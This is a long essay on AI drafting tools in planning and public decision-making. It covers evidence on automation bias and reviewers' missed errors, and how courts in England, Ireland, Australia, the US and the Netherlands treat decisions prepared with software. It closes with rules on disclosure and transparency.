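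Doctors have been tested on a task closer to an officer's review, reading a draft and deciding whether to send it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment from April 2025 in which primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some of which contained planted factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 75% of the doctors thought the drafts safe to use. Only 20 doctors took part, so the true rate could be much better or worse. They also worked in a simulation, where no real patients were at risk.

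*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from August 2025 in which training in AI didn't stop doctors from being misled by a language model's errors. All 44 doctors had completed a course on using AI. Half then diagnosed written cases with sound advice from a language model, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower, even though the doctors could choose whether to consult the model or ignore it.

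The pooled estimate for older medical software is milder than these results. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that faulty decision aids raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. Much of the difference may come from study design, because recent trials plant many errors in order to measure their effect. Errors are rarer in an office, but that doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In research on complacency, people stop watching a machine when it is reliable.

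### Whether warnings, explanations or source links help

The simplest remedy is to warn officers on screen that the draft may contain mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier work that warnings improve decisions, and some risk that they also make people distrust correct advice. If the same warning appears on every draft, it gives officers no reason to check any particular draft more closely.

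Explaining the system's recommendations has done little better. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, concludes that showing people the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. This makes sense, because a language model can write a reasonable-looking justification for either side of most planning arguments, and the justification makes its answer look more considered.

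Links to the source should help officers judge a draft, because they can follow the links and check it. Gosciak and colleagues suggest word-for-word quotations from the policy for this reason. But the research they cite shows that citations raise people's reported trust, and they were still testing whether citations also make answers more accurate. They add that checking depends on time and motivation, and nearly 37% of their participants failed an attention check during the study. Links also don't help an officer notice something the draft leaves out, such as a window.

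Having the source in view seems to matter more. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how often human reviewers notice omissions in notes that AI tools write from recordings of medical consultations. Most fall between a quarter and a third, but reviewers who had the source alongside caught about half. In one of the studies it cites, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not be especially bad at noticing omissions, at least when the material is short and in front of them. An officer who has read only the summary of the letters is working without the source in view.

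An experiment with 206 law students points to the same conclusion. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave some students AI summaries of legal complaints and others the original complaints with important passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut task time by 30% with no loss of measured quality, while summaries made no difference. The equivalent for an officer would be the neighbour's own letter with "2.1 metres" highlighted. The tool could still highlight the wrong sentence, but the officer would have the right one on the same page.

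A council might instead ask a second model to check the first. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of notes that were identical except for one fault. When the fault was something added or altered, the checking models scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When it was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers suggest that a missing fact leaves the model nothing to examine. The models did better when they first listed every fact in the recording and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6% of the complete ones.

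People could work in the same order. An officer who notes the facts in each letter before opening the draft has a list to check it against, and has formed a view before seeing the recommendation. But this uses up most of the time the summary was meant to save.

### A thousand drafts

An example with invented numbers shows how these findings combine. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 reports and 50 are wrong because they misstate a policy or ignore a material fact. A draft doesn't count as wrong just because someone might weigh the harms differently. The reviewing officer catches 60% of the wrong drafts, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. Suppose also that the same officer would get 30 wrong when writing all 1,000 reports without the tool.

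The council makes ten fewer wrong decisions with the tool. That advantage disappears if officers catch fewer than 40% of the faulty drafts, because more than 30 would then get through. The doctors in the experiment with planted errors caught about a third. At that rate, roughly 33 wrong drafts would get through, and the council would have done better without the tool. The same software could therefore improve decisions in one council and worsen them in another, depending on how carefully officers read the drafts. Neither council could tell which effect the software was having without counting the errors its officers missed.

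The count also doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose 20 of the 50 faulty drafts are faulty because the tool cannot read photographs. Nothing in those drafts looks odd, so the officer catches only three. The other 30 contain visible mistakes, such as a misquoted policy, and the officer catches 27. The totals are the same as before, with 30 caught and 20 missed, but 17 of the 20 missed drafts now have the same cause. Suppose too that all 17 harmed objectors who had sent photographs to show what the applicants' drawings leave out.

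The unaided officer's 30 mistakes would have many causes, including tiredness, a misread scale and a forgotten letter. If they fell equally on applicants and objectors, 15 would hurt objectors, compared with at least 17 when the officer uses the tool. Total errors fall by a third, but objectors are slightly worse off. Applicants, who could have appealed, gain the most.

In the tool's favour, if the council noticed the pattern, it could remove all 17 errors at once by fixing how the tool handles photographs. The 17 neighbours are unlikely to find each other, because each has only one complaint about one decision.

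### Where the saved time goes

The government expects officers to use the hours they save for difficult cases and site visits. In the trial with benefits caseworkers, suggestions saved almost no time. Caseworkers with suggestions took 37 seconds on the median question, and those without took 38, because reading a suggestion and deciding whether to believe it took as long as working out the answer. Doctors have had similar results with drafted messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and that measured time savings were inconsistent even where clinicians felt less burdened.

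In an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, staff who used generative AI to answer questions about documents finished 34% faster and scored 17% higher (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*). When they used it for data analysis, they were no faster and scored 12% lower. An officer's report involves both kinds of work, since finding the right policy resembles answering questions about documents, and checking a measurement against a drawing resembles data analysis.

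If officers save time, managers may well use it to give them more cases. In the largest field experiment on this question, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in Pakistan's trial courts to receive an AI drafting and research assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Court districts with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training resolved about 6.3% more cases each year. The judges did not report lighter workloads. Quality did not seem to suffer, and the rate of appeals fell slightly.

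This is the most encouraging result for drafting tools in public decisions, and the training probably explains much of it. Trained judges used the assistant four times as much as untrained ones, and more often to improve text than to answer open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. English planning could copy the training, but it could not rely on appeal rates for the same reassurance about quality. A falling rate would show only that fewer applicants were unhappy, because it leaves out neighbours who lose.

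Giving each officer more cases would bring back the conditions in which people check least. *One note in three* (2026), a census of 565 notes written by three commercial AI tools for doctors, found at least one verified failure in 31% of them. It warns that a doctor's sign-off is hard to sustain as a real check because such tools make so many notes possible. Some checks can safely be dropped. In a test of AI reports on about 200 public funding applications, *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) found that 76% of the verifications needed no human work, because they were either right or obviously wrong, as with a misplaced digit. Errors in judging whether a proposal harms a neighbour's living conditions are seldom that obvious.

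### Keeping the skill to review

Officers learn to review drafts by writing reports, so those who stop writing may gradually lose the skill, and new officers may never gain it. The European Commission (2026) found that civil servants value generative AI but worry about over-reliance and the erosion of their skills.

The most relevant experiment found no such loss in the short run. Four professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students an unfamiliar legal problem. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to pull the sources together did that task 50% to 70% better, and faster. All the students then applied the law to a client's case without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the researchers had predicted the opposite. Apparently, starting with a good account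 of the law helped the students apply it.

In the last stage, every student had 20 minutes to revise their work with AI. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The experiment lasted a few hours, so it could not detect skills fading over years, which the professors warn long-term use might cause. The students had also just read five sources closely, which puts them in a different position from an officer reviewing the ninth draft of the day.

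Experience seems to give some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

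Planning officers gain that kind of experience partly by writing reports. An officer who has written several hundred knows that householders' drawings often stop at the boundary, and wonders what is on the other side. A new officer who is given finished drafts may not learn to ask that question. Councils could guard against this by having every officer write some reports from scratch, perhaps one in ten, before seeing the tool's draft. They would lose part of the saving, but they would learn how often their officers reach a different answer without the tool.

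## What do courts do with a decision that a model helped to write?

If an officer signs a draft that leaves out the neighbour's window, the neighbour can get the approval cancelled only through judicial review. Judges have had few chances to rule on planning decisions written with a language model. The best-known dispute is in Ireland, where the planning authority discarded a report before any court had to consider it.

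### Aughinish Alumina

Aughinish Alumina runs the European Union's largest alumina refinery, on the Shannon Estuary in County Limerick. Refining leaves a caustic waste called red mud, which the company stores beside the plant. The store will be full in 2030, and the company wants to raise parts of it by 12 metres so that the plant can run until 2039.

An Bord Pleanála, the national planning board since replaced by An Coimisiún Pleanála, first approved the plan in August 2022 but stopped defending that permission the following year. The Irish Times' *An Bord Pleanála concedes in challenge to approval of increased disposal capacity* (2023) attributes the concession to the board's failure to consider a submission from An Taisce, an environmental charity. ChatGPT came out three months after the board's decision, so the board had overlooked this objection without using a model.

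The application went back to the board. In Ireland an inspector writes the report and board members make the decision. In October 2024 the board's minutes recorded a concern that parts of the new report "may have been written following interaction with an external technology system", according to The Journal's *An Bord Pleanála raised concerns over use of ChatGPT for inspector's report*. The system was ChatGPT, and the inspector had told the board about using it. The board says the inspector used it only to edit and format parts of the text. AlCircle's *Aughinish Alumina red mud expansion stalled after Irish High Court ruling*, a trade news article, describes the report as AI-generated, which goes well beyond the board's account.

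The board scrapped the report, took the inspector off the case, and gave the file to a second inspector and a new group of board members. It also cut off access to AI software on its systems and reminded staff that it prohibited unapproved technology. But it told The Journal that the incident had confirmed its need for a generative AI tool of its own.

The new members approved the expansion in March 2025, and two environmental groups asked the High Court to review the permission. One of them, Environmental Trust Ireland, based its case partly on the ChatGPT episode. The first inspector's name appeared in the minutes of the March meeting, and the group questioned whether the inspector had left the case. The board replied that the inspector took no part in it after November 2024.

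The High Court quashed the permission on 19 June 2026 in *Environmental Trust Ireland -v- An Coimisiún Pleanála*. According to AlCircle, Mr Justice Holland found that the commission had not adequately considered the flood risk assessment in the county's development plan. He also doubted its conclusion that the seepage of alkaline liquid through the base of the store would stay insignificant. He sent the application back for "further and better consideration" of both issues, without finding the expansion unsafe.

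The judge also found that software had altered some of the commission's records after the event and left them "materially false", according to Irish Legal News' *High Court quashes Aughinish Alumina expansion in landmark environmental ruling* (2026). They were signed records of who had attended meetings, and the falsification was inadvertent, according to The Irish Times' *Judge insists An Coimisiún Pleanála ‘falsified’ records in Aughinish Alumina case* (2026). The judge refused the commission's request to remove the word "falsified" from his judgment. He credited Environmental Trust Ireland with "a considerable service" for uncovering the problem during the lawsuit.

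None of these accounts attributes the quashing to ChatGPT. Because of a chatbot, the board had replaced an inspector, a report and the members who would decide the case. The new permission was still quashed, on grounds that would be just as serious in a report written without a chatbot.

The case therefore leaves open what a court would do with a permission based on a model's draft. A challenger would have to show that no official really made the decision or that the reasoning was unlawful, and then answer the argument that the fault made no difference to the outcome.

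### Did an official decide?

*Morgan v United States* (1936) is a leading American case on whether officials must consider the evidence themselves. Firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. The law entitled the firms to a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear", meaning the person responsible for the order.

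The Court allowed the Secretary's assistants to take, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as he considered it before deciding. A tool that summarises submissions fits quite easily into the assistants' role. On this reasoning, an official may use one but must weigh the evidence before adopting its conclusions.

When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, a lower court had let the firms' lawyers question the Secretary about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, because courts should no more probe an official's mind than a judge's. Later decisions allow such questions when a challenger has strong evidence of bad faith, or when the official recorded no reasons when making the decision.

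American law requires some officials to consider the evidence, but usually stops challengers from asking them whether they did. This was easier to defend when somebody in the agency had to write the reasons, because a careful paragraph about a spring showed that at least one person had thought about it. A model can now write that paragraph even if nobody has thought about the spring. The document is therefore weaker evidence of thought than it was in 1941, but the rule that judges should look to it hasn't changed.

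In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court directly considered whether a decision requires thought. A tax officer had entered details into a template system, which produced a letter to a man with a large tax debt. He understood the letter to mean that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 as full payment, including interest. He paid it, and the tax office then pursued him for more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

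The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act, and that the officer had not gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that officials shouldn't be able to disown a letter that looked like a decision by pointing to what they had or had not been thinking.

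*Pintarich* does not bind English judges, and it gives only weak support to an objector who argues that an officer who merely clicked "approve" on a model's draft decided nothing. The tax officer never meant to waive the interest, but a planning officer who approves an extension does mean to approve it, however little thought went into it. The rule also hurt the taxpayer in *Pintarich*, and it could hurt people in planning too, since a family might lose its permission after building the extension.

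English law also bars officials from simply adopting someone else's decision, a rule closer to the objector's complaint. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An officer who approved whatever PlanAssist recommended would be open to the same criticism. But the housing minister had stated his policy in the decision letter, and an officer is unlikely to write that they always follow the software.

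The most useful precedent for someone whose point was left out of a summary is also Australian. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a mining company had written to the government to correct a misleading account of where a uranium deposit lay. Officials left the correction out of the briefing they prepared for a new minister, who then approved a grant of the land. The High Court of Australia held that the minister had failed to consider something the law required him to. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers may rely on summaries, but reasoned that a minister who relies entirely on one bears the consequences if it omits an important fact. That reasoning does not depend on who or what wrote the summary. Unlike most objectors, however, the company could show what the briefing contained.

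### Was the reasoning sound?

Most English challenges to planning permission attack the officer's report. The Court of Appeal set out the test for these challenges in *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling Borough Council* (2017), in which an objector failed to overturn permission for four houses in Kent. Lord Justice Lindblom explained that judges should read officers' reports fairly and not too strictly, remembering that they are written for councillors who know the area. A court will intervene only if the officer significantly misled the committee, nobody corrected the mistake before the vote, and the decision would or might have been different without it.

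He gave examples of reports that could fail this test. An officer might make a serious mistake of fact, misinterpret a policy, or fail to deal with a matter on which the committee needed explicit advice. The last example matters most here because it covers an omission.

In a September 2026 ruling, a challenger won without any suggestion that AI was involved. In 2023 the London Borough of Hounslow refused permission for 104 flats and offices on the site of an empty office block in Chiswick, but a planning inspector allowed the developer's appeal. A developer then proposed 132 flats. The officer's report compared the two schemes and called the first deficient in some respects, although the inspector had found those features acceptable. The committee approved the larger scheme in August 2025.

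Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers' report* describes the challenge by the Old Chiswick Protection Society, a local conservation group. The council argued that councillors knew about the appeal and could reasonably prefer the new scheme. Judge Emma Kelly held that the report had misled the councillors. They had compared the new scheme with one that looked substandard, instead of asking whether it improved on an acceptable one. She wrote that it "benefits no one" for officers to give advice that they know an inspector has rejected.

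A drafting tool could easily make the same mistake. If it searched the council's files for earlier decisions on the site, it might find the 2023 refusal, with its detailed reasons, and miss the appeal that overturned it. The draft would read well and cite a genuine document. Objectors would have a fair chance of catching the mistake, as the society did in Chiswick, because two published documents would contradict each other.

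The *Mansell* test assumes that one person writes the report and others rely on it. For a delegated decision on a house extension, the officer traditionally wrote the report and made the decision, so the report was mainly a record of the officer's own thinking. An officer who reviews a model's draft is in the same position as councillors, reading an account of the case that they did not write. A judge could sensibly ask whether the draft misled the officer, but would have to see the draft first.

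### American review after *Seven County*

In the United States, federal courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency can fail this test by ignoring an important aspect of the problem, or by giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made the test considerably easier for agencies to pass in cases under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

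The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The agency's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that it had not adequately examined the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that agencies did not have to study the effects of such separate projects. He also told courts to give agencies substantial deference over what to study and in how much detail. He wrote that even a flawed statement need not cancel an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after adding the missing analysis.

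The rancher could still win after *Seven County*. The mine's own pumps would dry up her spring, so the agency could not treat the damage as the effect of someone else's project. If her letter was in the record and the final statement ignored the spring, she could argue that the agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. She would have a harder time if the statement contained a generic sentence about local water. The agency would reply that it had considered water and she only wanted more detail, and judges now defer to agencies on questions of detail.

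Judges defer to agencies partly because they assume that agency staff have relevant expertise and have used it. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, asks whether that assumption should extend to an AI-generated impact statement, or whether courts should treat such a statement as expert evidence. Saren proposes a mixed approach, in which judges would decide questions of law for themselves and examine the technical reliability of the AI's work under the *Daubert* standard. American trial judges use that standard to decide whether to admit expert evidence, by asking, for example, whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it goes wrong.

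The proposal suits predictive models better than drafting software. An engineer can measure the error rate of a model that predicts groundwater levels by comparing its predictions with well readings. Drafting software has average scores on tests such as *DraftNEPABench*, but a judge could not tell from a good average whether a particular statement left out a spring. A *Daubert* inquiry into the software would also often need evidence from outside the administrative record.

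In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and Saren expects courts to look harder at AI-generated statements as a result. This is doubtful for the parts of a statement that a model would usually draft, because *Seven County* confirmed in 2025 that courts still defer to agencies on factual and technical judgements.

Saren argues more convincingly that a statement is most open to legal challenge if nobody can trace its reasoning or if the public had no meaningful say. Saren writes that pressure for speed makes AI "both a potential compliance enabler and a legal vulnerability", because an agency with a deadline may adopt a tool before it can explain or supervise what the tool does. Saren recommends systems that outsiders can audit, and human oversight at the critical stages.

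It also reports that more than half of NEPA suits against the US Forest Service have alleged that the agency wrongly skipped an environmental assessment or an impact statement. If that pattern holds, agencies may face a greater legal risk with software that helps decide whether a project needs a full study than with software that helps write one.

Former federal officials warn more broadly that courts may overturn rules an agency made with AI's help. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg story, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Federal law requires reasoned decisions, but Hans van Oostrom, who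 directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

That difficulty alone probably would not lead a court to strike down a rule. Since 1941 courts have mostly declined to examine an official's thought process, and they judge the reasons the agency gave. The danger to agencies is that sorting comments by sentiment leaves out the points they make. A hydrologist who writes that the agency has used the wrong rainfall data and someone who dislikes the government are both labelled "opposed". If the agency counts both letters and answers neither, an opponent's lawyer can compare the hydrologist's comment with the final rule and show a judge that the agency ignored a significant point, even without knowing that AI was involved.

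### Did the error matter?

Courts often find a mistake and leave the decision in place. Since 2015, English judges have had to refuse a remedy if the error is highly unlikely to have made a substantial difference to the outcome for the claimant, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. American courts also disregard harmless errors. Irish courts take a similar approach and expect the challenger to prove the defect, according to Casemine's *Harmless Error, Irish-Language Obligations and Environmental Assessment*, a commentary on a 2025 wind farm case.

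In October 2026 the English High Court applied this kind of reasoning to a legal authority that does not exist. *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* concerned a 14-year-old boy facing prosecution over something he allegedly did at 11. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior prosecutor decided on 21 April to continue the case, citing a Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*, three times in her written record. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing, and found that there was no such decision as *R v J*.

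The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords case from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions she had relied on were not in that case either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", asked whether it mattered to the outcome, and wrote that "our firm answer is no". They dismissed the boy's claim.

According to Bot Mutiny, the judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that the false citation came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search, but the Crown Prosecution Service has acknowledged only that the mistake came from online legal research. A second prosecutor gave approval without catching the error, and the citation stayed in the file for more than five months. It came to light because the boy's lawyers obtained the document and looked up the case.

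*LYC* is a criminal case, but planning judges also ask whether a decision can stand without the faulty part. If an officer's report gives five good reasons for approval and a sixth that relies on an invented appeal decision, the permission will probably survive. If the invented decision was the officer's only reason for disregarding the 45-degree test, it probably won't. The rule is sensible, since quashing every decision that contained a mistake would waste much time and often lead to the same result. But it also means that an authority can leave a fabricated citation in its reasons with no consequence beyond embarrassment.

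At this stage, a challenge based on an omission may be more likely to succeed than one based on a false citation. A judge can disregard a false citation and consider the reasons that remain. But if nobody weighed the loss of light to a kitchen, for example, the judge would have to guess how much weight an officer would have given it, and judges regard that as the officer's job. The objector's difficulty is that she first has to prove that nobody weighed it.

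### Hasn't someone else always written the draft?

Defenders of drafting tools can point out that courts have never required officials to write their own documents. Junior planners draft reports for senior ones to sign. Consultants write most of the text in many American impact statements, and since 2023 NEPA has expressly allowed agencies to let project developers prepare these statements under agency supervision.

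Courts have tolerated even judges adopting text that others wrote. In *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt the winning side's draft findings word for word, but held that the findings still count as the judge's own. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), an English judge had copied nearly all of his judgment from one barrister's written submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly disapproved but upheld the result, because the judge had done enough to show that he had considered the other side's case. Under these rulings, a permission would not be unlawful merely because a model wrote the words. If ChatGPT only tidied the Aughinish inspector's text, a court might well have accepted the report that the board scrapped.

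People who draft decisions for others also make the mistakes that people fear from models. The Ditch's *Here's what a Bord Pleanála inspector copied-and-pasted from a developer's application* shows that an Irish inspector copied a false statement from a developer's application into her report on a large housing scheme, although her own photographs contradicted it. The board accepted the report and granted permission, but a High Court challenge later stopped the project.

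This argument succeeds against a blanket rule that model-written decisions are invalid, but it is less convincing as a reason to change nothing, because a junior planner has read the file. When she condenses the neighbour's letter to "concerns about light", she has at least seen the photograph, and she may mention it to her manager or remember it when the revised drawings arrive. If the claim reaches court, she can make a statement about what she read. If a model condensed the letter, it is possible that nobody at the council has read it.

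Developers' consultants are a closer comparison, since the authority may not know how they worked and they have an interest in the result. Courts accept consultants' drafts on the understanding that the authority checks them independently. It is fair to require the same check of a model's draft, but the experiments on doctors and caseworkers give reason to doubt that an official's signature proves the official did it.

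### The kitchen window in court

Under the presumption of regularity, courts in England and the United States generally assume that officials have done their jobs properly until a challenger produces evidence that they did not. A court will usually believe an officer who writes that they have taken all representations into account. The presumption saves courts from investigating every routine decision, and it is probably correct most of the time. The Aughinish case shows its limits. Even the signed records of who was in the room were wrong, and nobody established this until a campaign group sued.

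Suppose the extension does cross the 45-degree line from the neighbour's window, the tool left out her measurement, and the officer never opened her letter. Her chances in court depend on the wording the officer signed.

The officer might have signed a statement that the extension does not cross the line from any neighbouring window. The objector would most like to find this error, because she can disprove it with a tape measure. English courts can treat a mistake about an established and verifiable fact as a legal error if it played a material part in the decision and the claimant was not responsible for it. The error also shows that the officer can't have read her letter carefully.

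A cautious draft would be worse for her. It might say, "Neighbours' concerns about light have been taken into account, and the relationship between the two houses is acceptable", which could describe thousands of extensions. The judge would read it benevolently, as *Mansell* requires, and might infer that the officer had looked at her letter and found the harm tolerable. She could argue that the officer had to explicitly address the loss of light to a kitchen's only window. One judge might agree, but another could reasonably decide that a short report on a small extension need not discuss each window. The council might also produce a statement from the officer saying they read every letter that month. Judges are wary of reasons first given after a claim has begun, but she would find it hard to contradict an officer who honestly believed they had.

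Suppose instead that a better tool had kept the measurement. The report mentions the window and the 2.1 metres, accepts that the extension crosses the line, and concludes that the harm is limited because the kitchen is small and nobody sits in it. If the officer approved this after ten seconds, nobody with authority has really weighed her objection. But she would almost certainly lose in court, because the reasons deal with her point, apply the council's policy and reach a conclusion that a reasonable planner could reach. As models improve, fewer reports will contain the kind of error that shows a judge how little the officer did.

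Even though the statement about the 45-degree line was false, the council could argue that the mistake made no difference, because it gives small kitchens little protection and would very likely have approved the extension anyway. Her best reply would be that a proper assessment might have led the officer to ask for a smaller extension. To show what the officer considered, she would need the tool's draft and some record of whether anyone had opened her photograph.

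## Can an objector find out that a model was used, and check what it did?

After the approval, the neighbour has her own letter and the officer's report, but neither shows whether the council used software to process her letter for the report. To find out what happened, she may need three separate things: notice that the council used a model, the documents and instructions the model received, and the text it produced before the officer edited it.

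A line in the report stating that PlanAssist helped to prepare it would not show that the tool had left out her window, and the officer might have read her letter anyway. But without that notice, she has no reason to ask for anything else. The White House's *Notice and Explanation*, part of a non-binding AI blueprint published under President Biden, treats clear notice as a prerequisite for the blueprint's other protections.

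The model's inputs could prove that the draft did not take account of an objector's evidence. A list of files might show that the tool received the text of her letter without the photograph, or that the agent assessing light received only a one-line summary. The instructions might explain why. If they required a 20-word summary of each letter, other people's measurements have probably been lost too. But the inputs don't show what the officer did, and the officer may have opened the photograph later.

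To find out whether the officer considered her objection, an objector needs the model's unedited draft. If the signed report repeats the draft's paragraph on light word for word, and the system has no record of anyone opening her letter, she has some evidence against the courts' presumption that officials did their job. But the draft could also help the council. If it found no harm and the officer changed this to "some harm to the kitchen's only window, but acceptable", that edit would be the council's best evidence that somebody thought about her objection. A careful council therefore has its own reason to keep the draft.

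### The AERIUS ruling

The leading precedent on this kind of disclosure comes from Dutch farming. Ammonia from manure settles as nitrogen on bogs and heaths, where it harms plants that need poor soil. In 2015 the Dutch government started a programme that let new and growing businesses use up part of an expected fall in nitrogen pollution. Authorities had to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen each project would add to protected land.

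Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017) is a ruling by the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with public authorities, on permits for six farms in North Brabant. One was for a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, which would add up to 2.99 moles of nitrogen (about 42 grams) a year to each hectare of a protected peat bog. A conservation group that manages the bog with volunteers challenged the permits, complaining, among other things, that outsiders could hardly see the assumptions and calculations behind the programme and AERIUS.

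The court accepted that software made permitting more efficient and that a six-year programme had to rest on assumptions. But it warned that partly automated decision-making could look like a "black box" to outsiders, and that people who could not check the basis of a decision would be at a disadvantage in court. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and without being asked, in a form accessible to outsiders. People could then have an expert examine them and contest them with reasons, and a judge could review the result.

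The court applied this test straight away. The programme included a forecast that average nitrogen deposits would fall by 385 moles per hectare a year between 2012 and 2030, with 315 of that coming from existing policies. The group pointed out that measured ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The province, which had issued the permits, replied that the calculations allowed for this, but the court found nothing in the published documents showing how, and upheld the objection.

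It also upheld an objection about a safety margin. The programme assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year, a deliberately high figure, to leave room for disappointing results. But it did not state the growth actually expected, so nobody could calculate the size of the margin. The group won both points without proving that the forecasts were wrong, because the government had not shown how it had reached them.

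The ruling gave the ministers a chance to repair these defects, but the programme collapsed over European habitat law instead. The EU's Court of Justice answered the Dutch court's questions about that law in November 2018, and the Raad van State then held in *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019) that authorities could not base permits on the programme. Lawyers had written plenty about the 2017 rulings by then, but Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that they had overlooked the part about software.

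The Dutch court put the duty on the ministers who had designed the system, although a province had granted the permits. Responsibility is now similarly divided in English planning. Barnet decides an application, but the ministry and its suppliers control how PlanAssist works, so a duty on Barnet alone might produce very little information. However, the ruling does not bind English courts. It also rested partly on the strict rule that authorities must be certain a project will not damage a protected habitat, and that rule does not apply to a dispute over a kitchen window.

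### What a council could publish about a language model

The *AERIUS* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a tool that anyone can use, so someone who doubts a permit can enter the farm's details and check the number. However, the entry's impact assessment field is blank.

A council could publish the choices and data behind a language model's output in the same way. The choices include which model to use and what instructions to give it, and the data are the application, the letters and the policies. But there is no equivalent of the assumptions, because nobody wrote down how much weight the model gives to a small kitchen. That weight depends on billions of numbers set during training, and publishing them would not help the neighbour. The model may also produce a different paragraph from the same file on another day. PlanAssist's audit trail could include the model's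 own account of its reasoning, but that account is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

An objector can still test what the model does. If the council kept the model's version number, the instructions and the neighbour's letter as the tool received it, an expert could run the summary again 100 times. If 30 of those summaries left out the 2.1 metres, the omission was not a rare error, and summaries of other neighbours' letters have probably left out measurements too. If none did, the fault probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the council uploaded the letter.

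Rerunning the tool only works while the supplier still offers the same version of the model, and suppliers retire old models. The council therefore needs to save the tool's original output as well as the means to reproduce it. It should also keep the source passages the tool retrieved. If the tool never retrieved the council's 45-degree test, it did not apply that test in its finding on light, however confident the paragraph sounds. Logs of which documents the officer opened would also help, although an officer can open a letter without reading it.

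The ministry could publish PlanAssist's version, main instructions and test results once, on a national website, and update them whenever the tool changed. The council would put the draft and the list of inputs beside the officer's report on its planning register, after removing personal details from the letters.

### British disclosure rules

Britain's main disclosure rule is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of their software. Central government departments must complete a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people, with narrow exemptions such as national security. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages councils to complete one. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, a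 short description for the general public and a more technical one for specialists.

PlanAssist appears to qualify for a transparency record, because the housing ministry is a central department and a tool that recommends refusing an extension almost certainly influences the decision. But a record for PlanAssist, under its current or earlier name, is hard to find. In June 2026 the government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations, including the ministry and four of the fifteen PlanAssist councils, but they may have been listed for other tools. The page also has categories for tools at the pre-deployment and pilot stages, so being on trial doesn't seem to be a reason to delay publishing a record.

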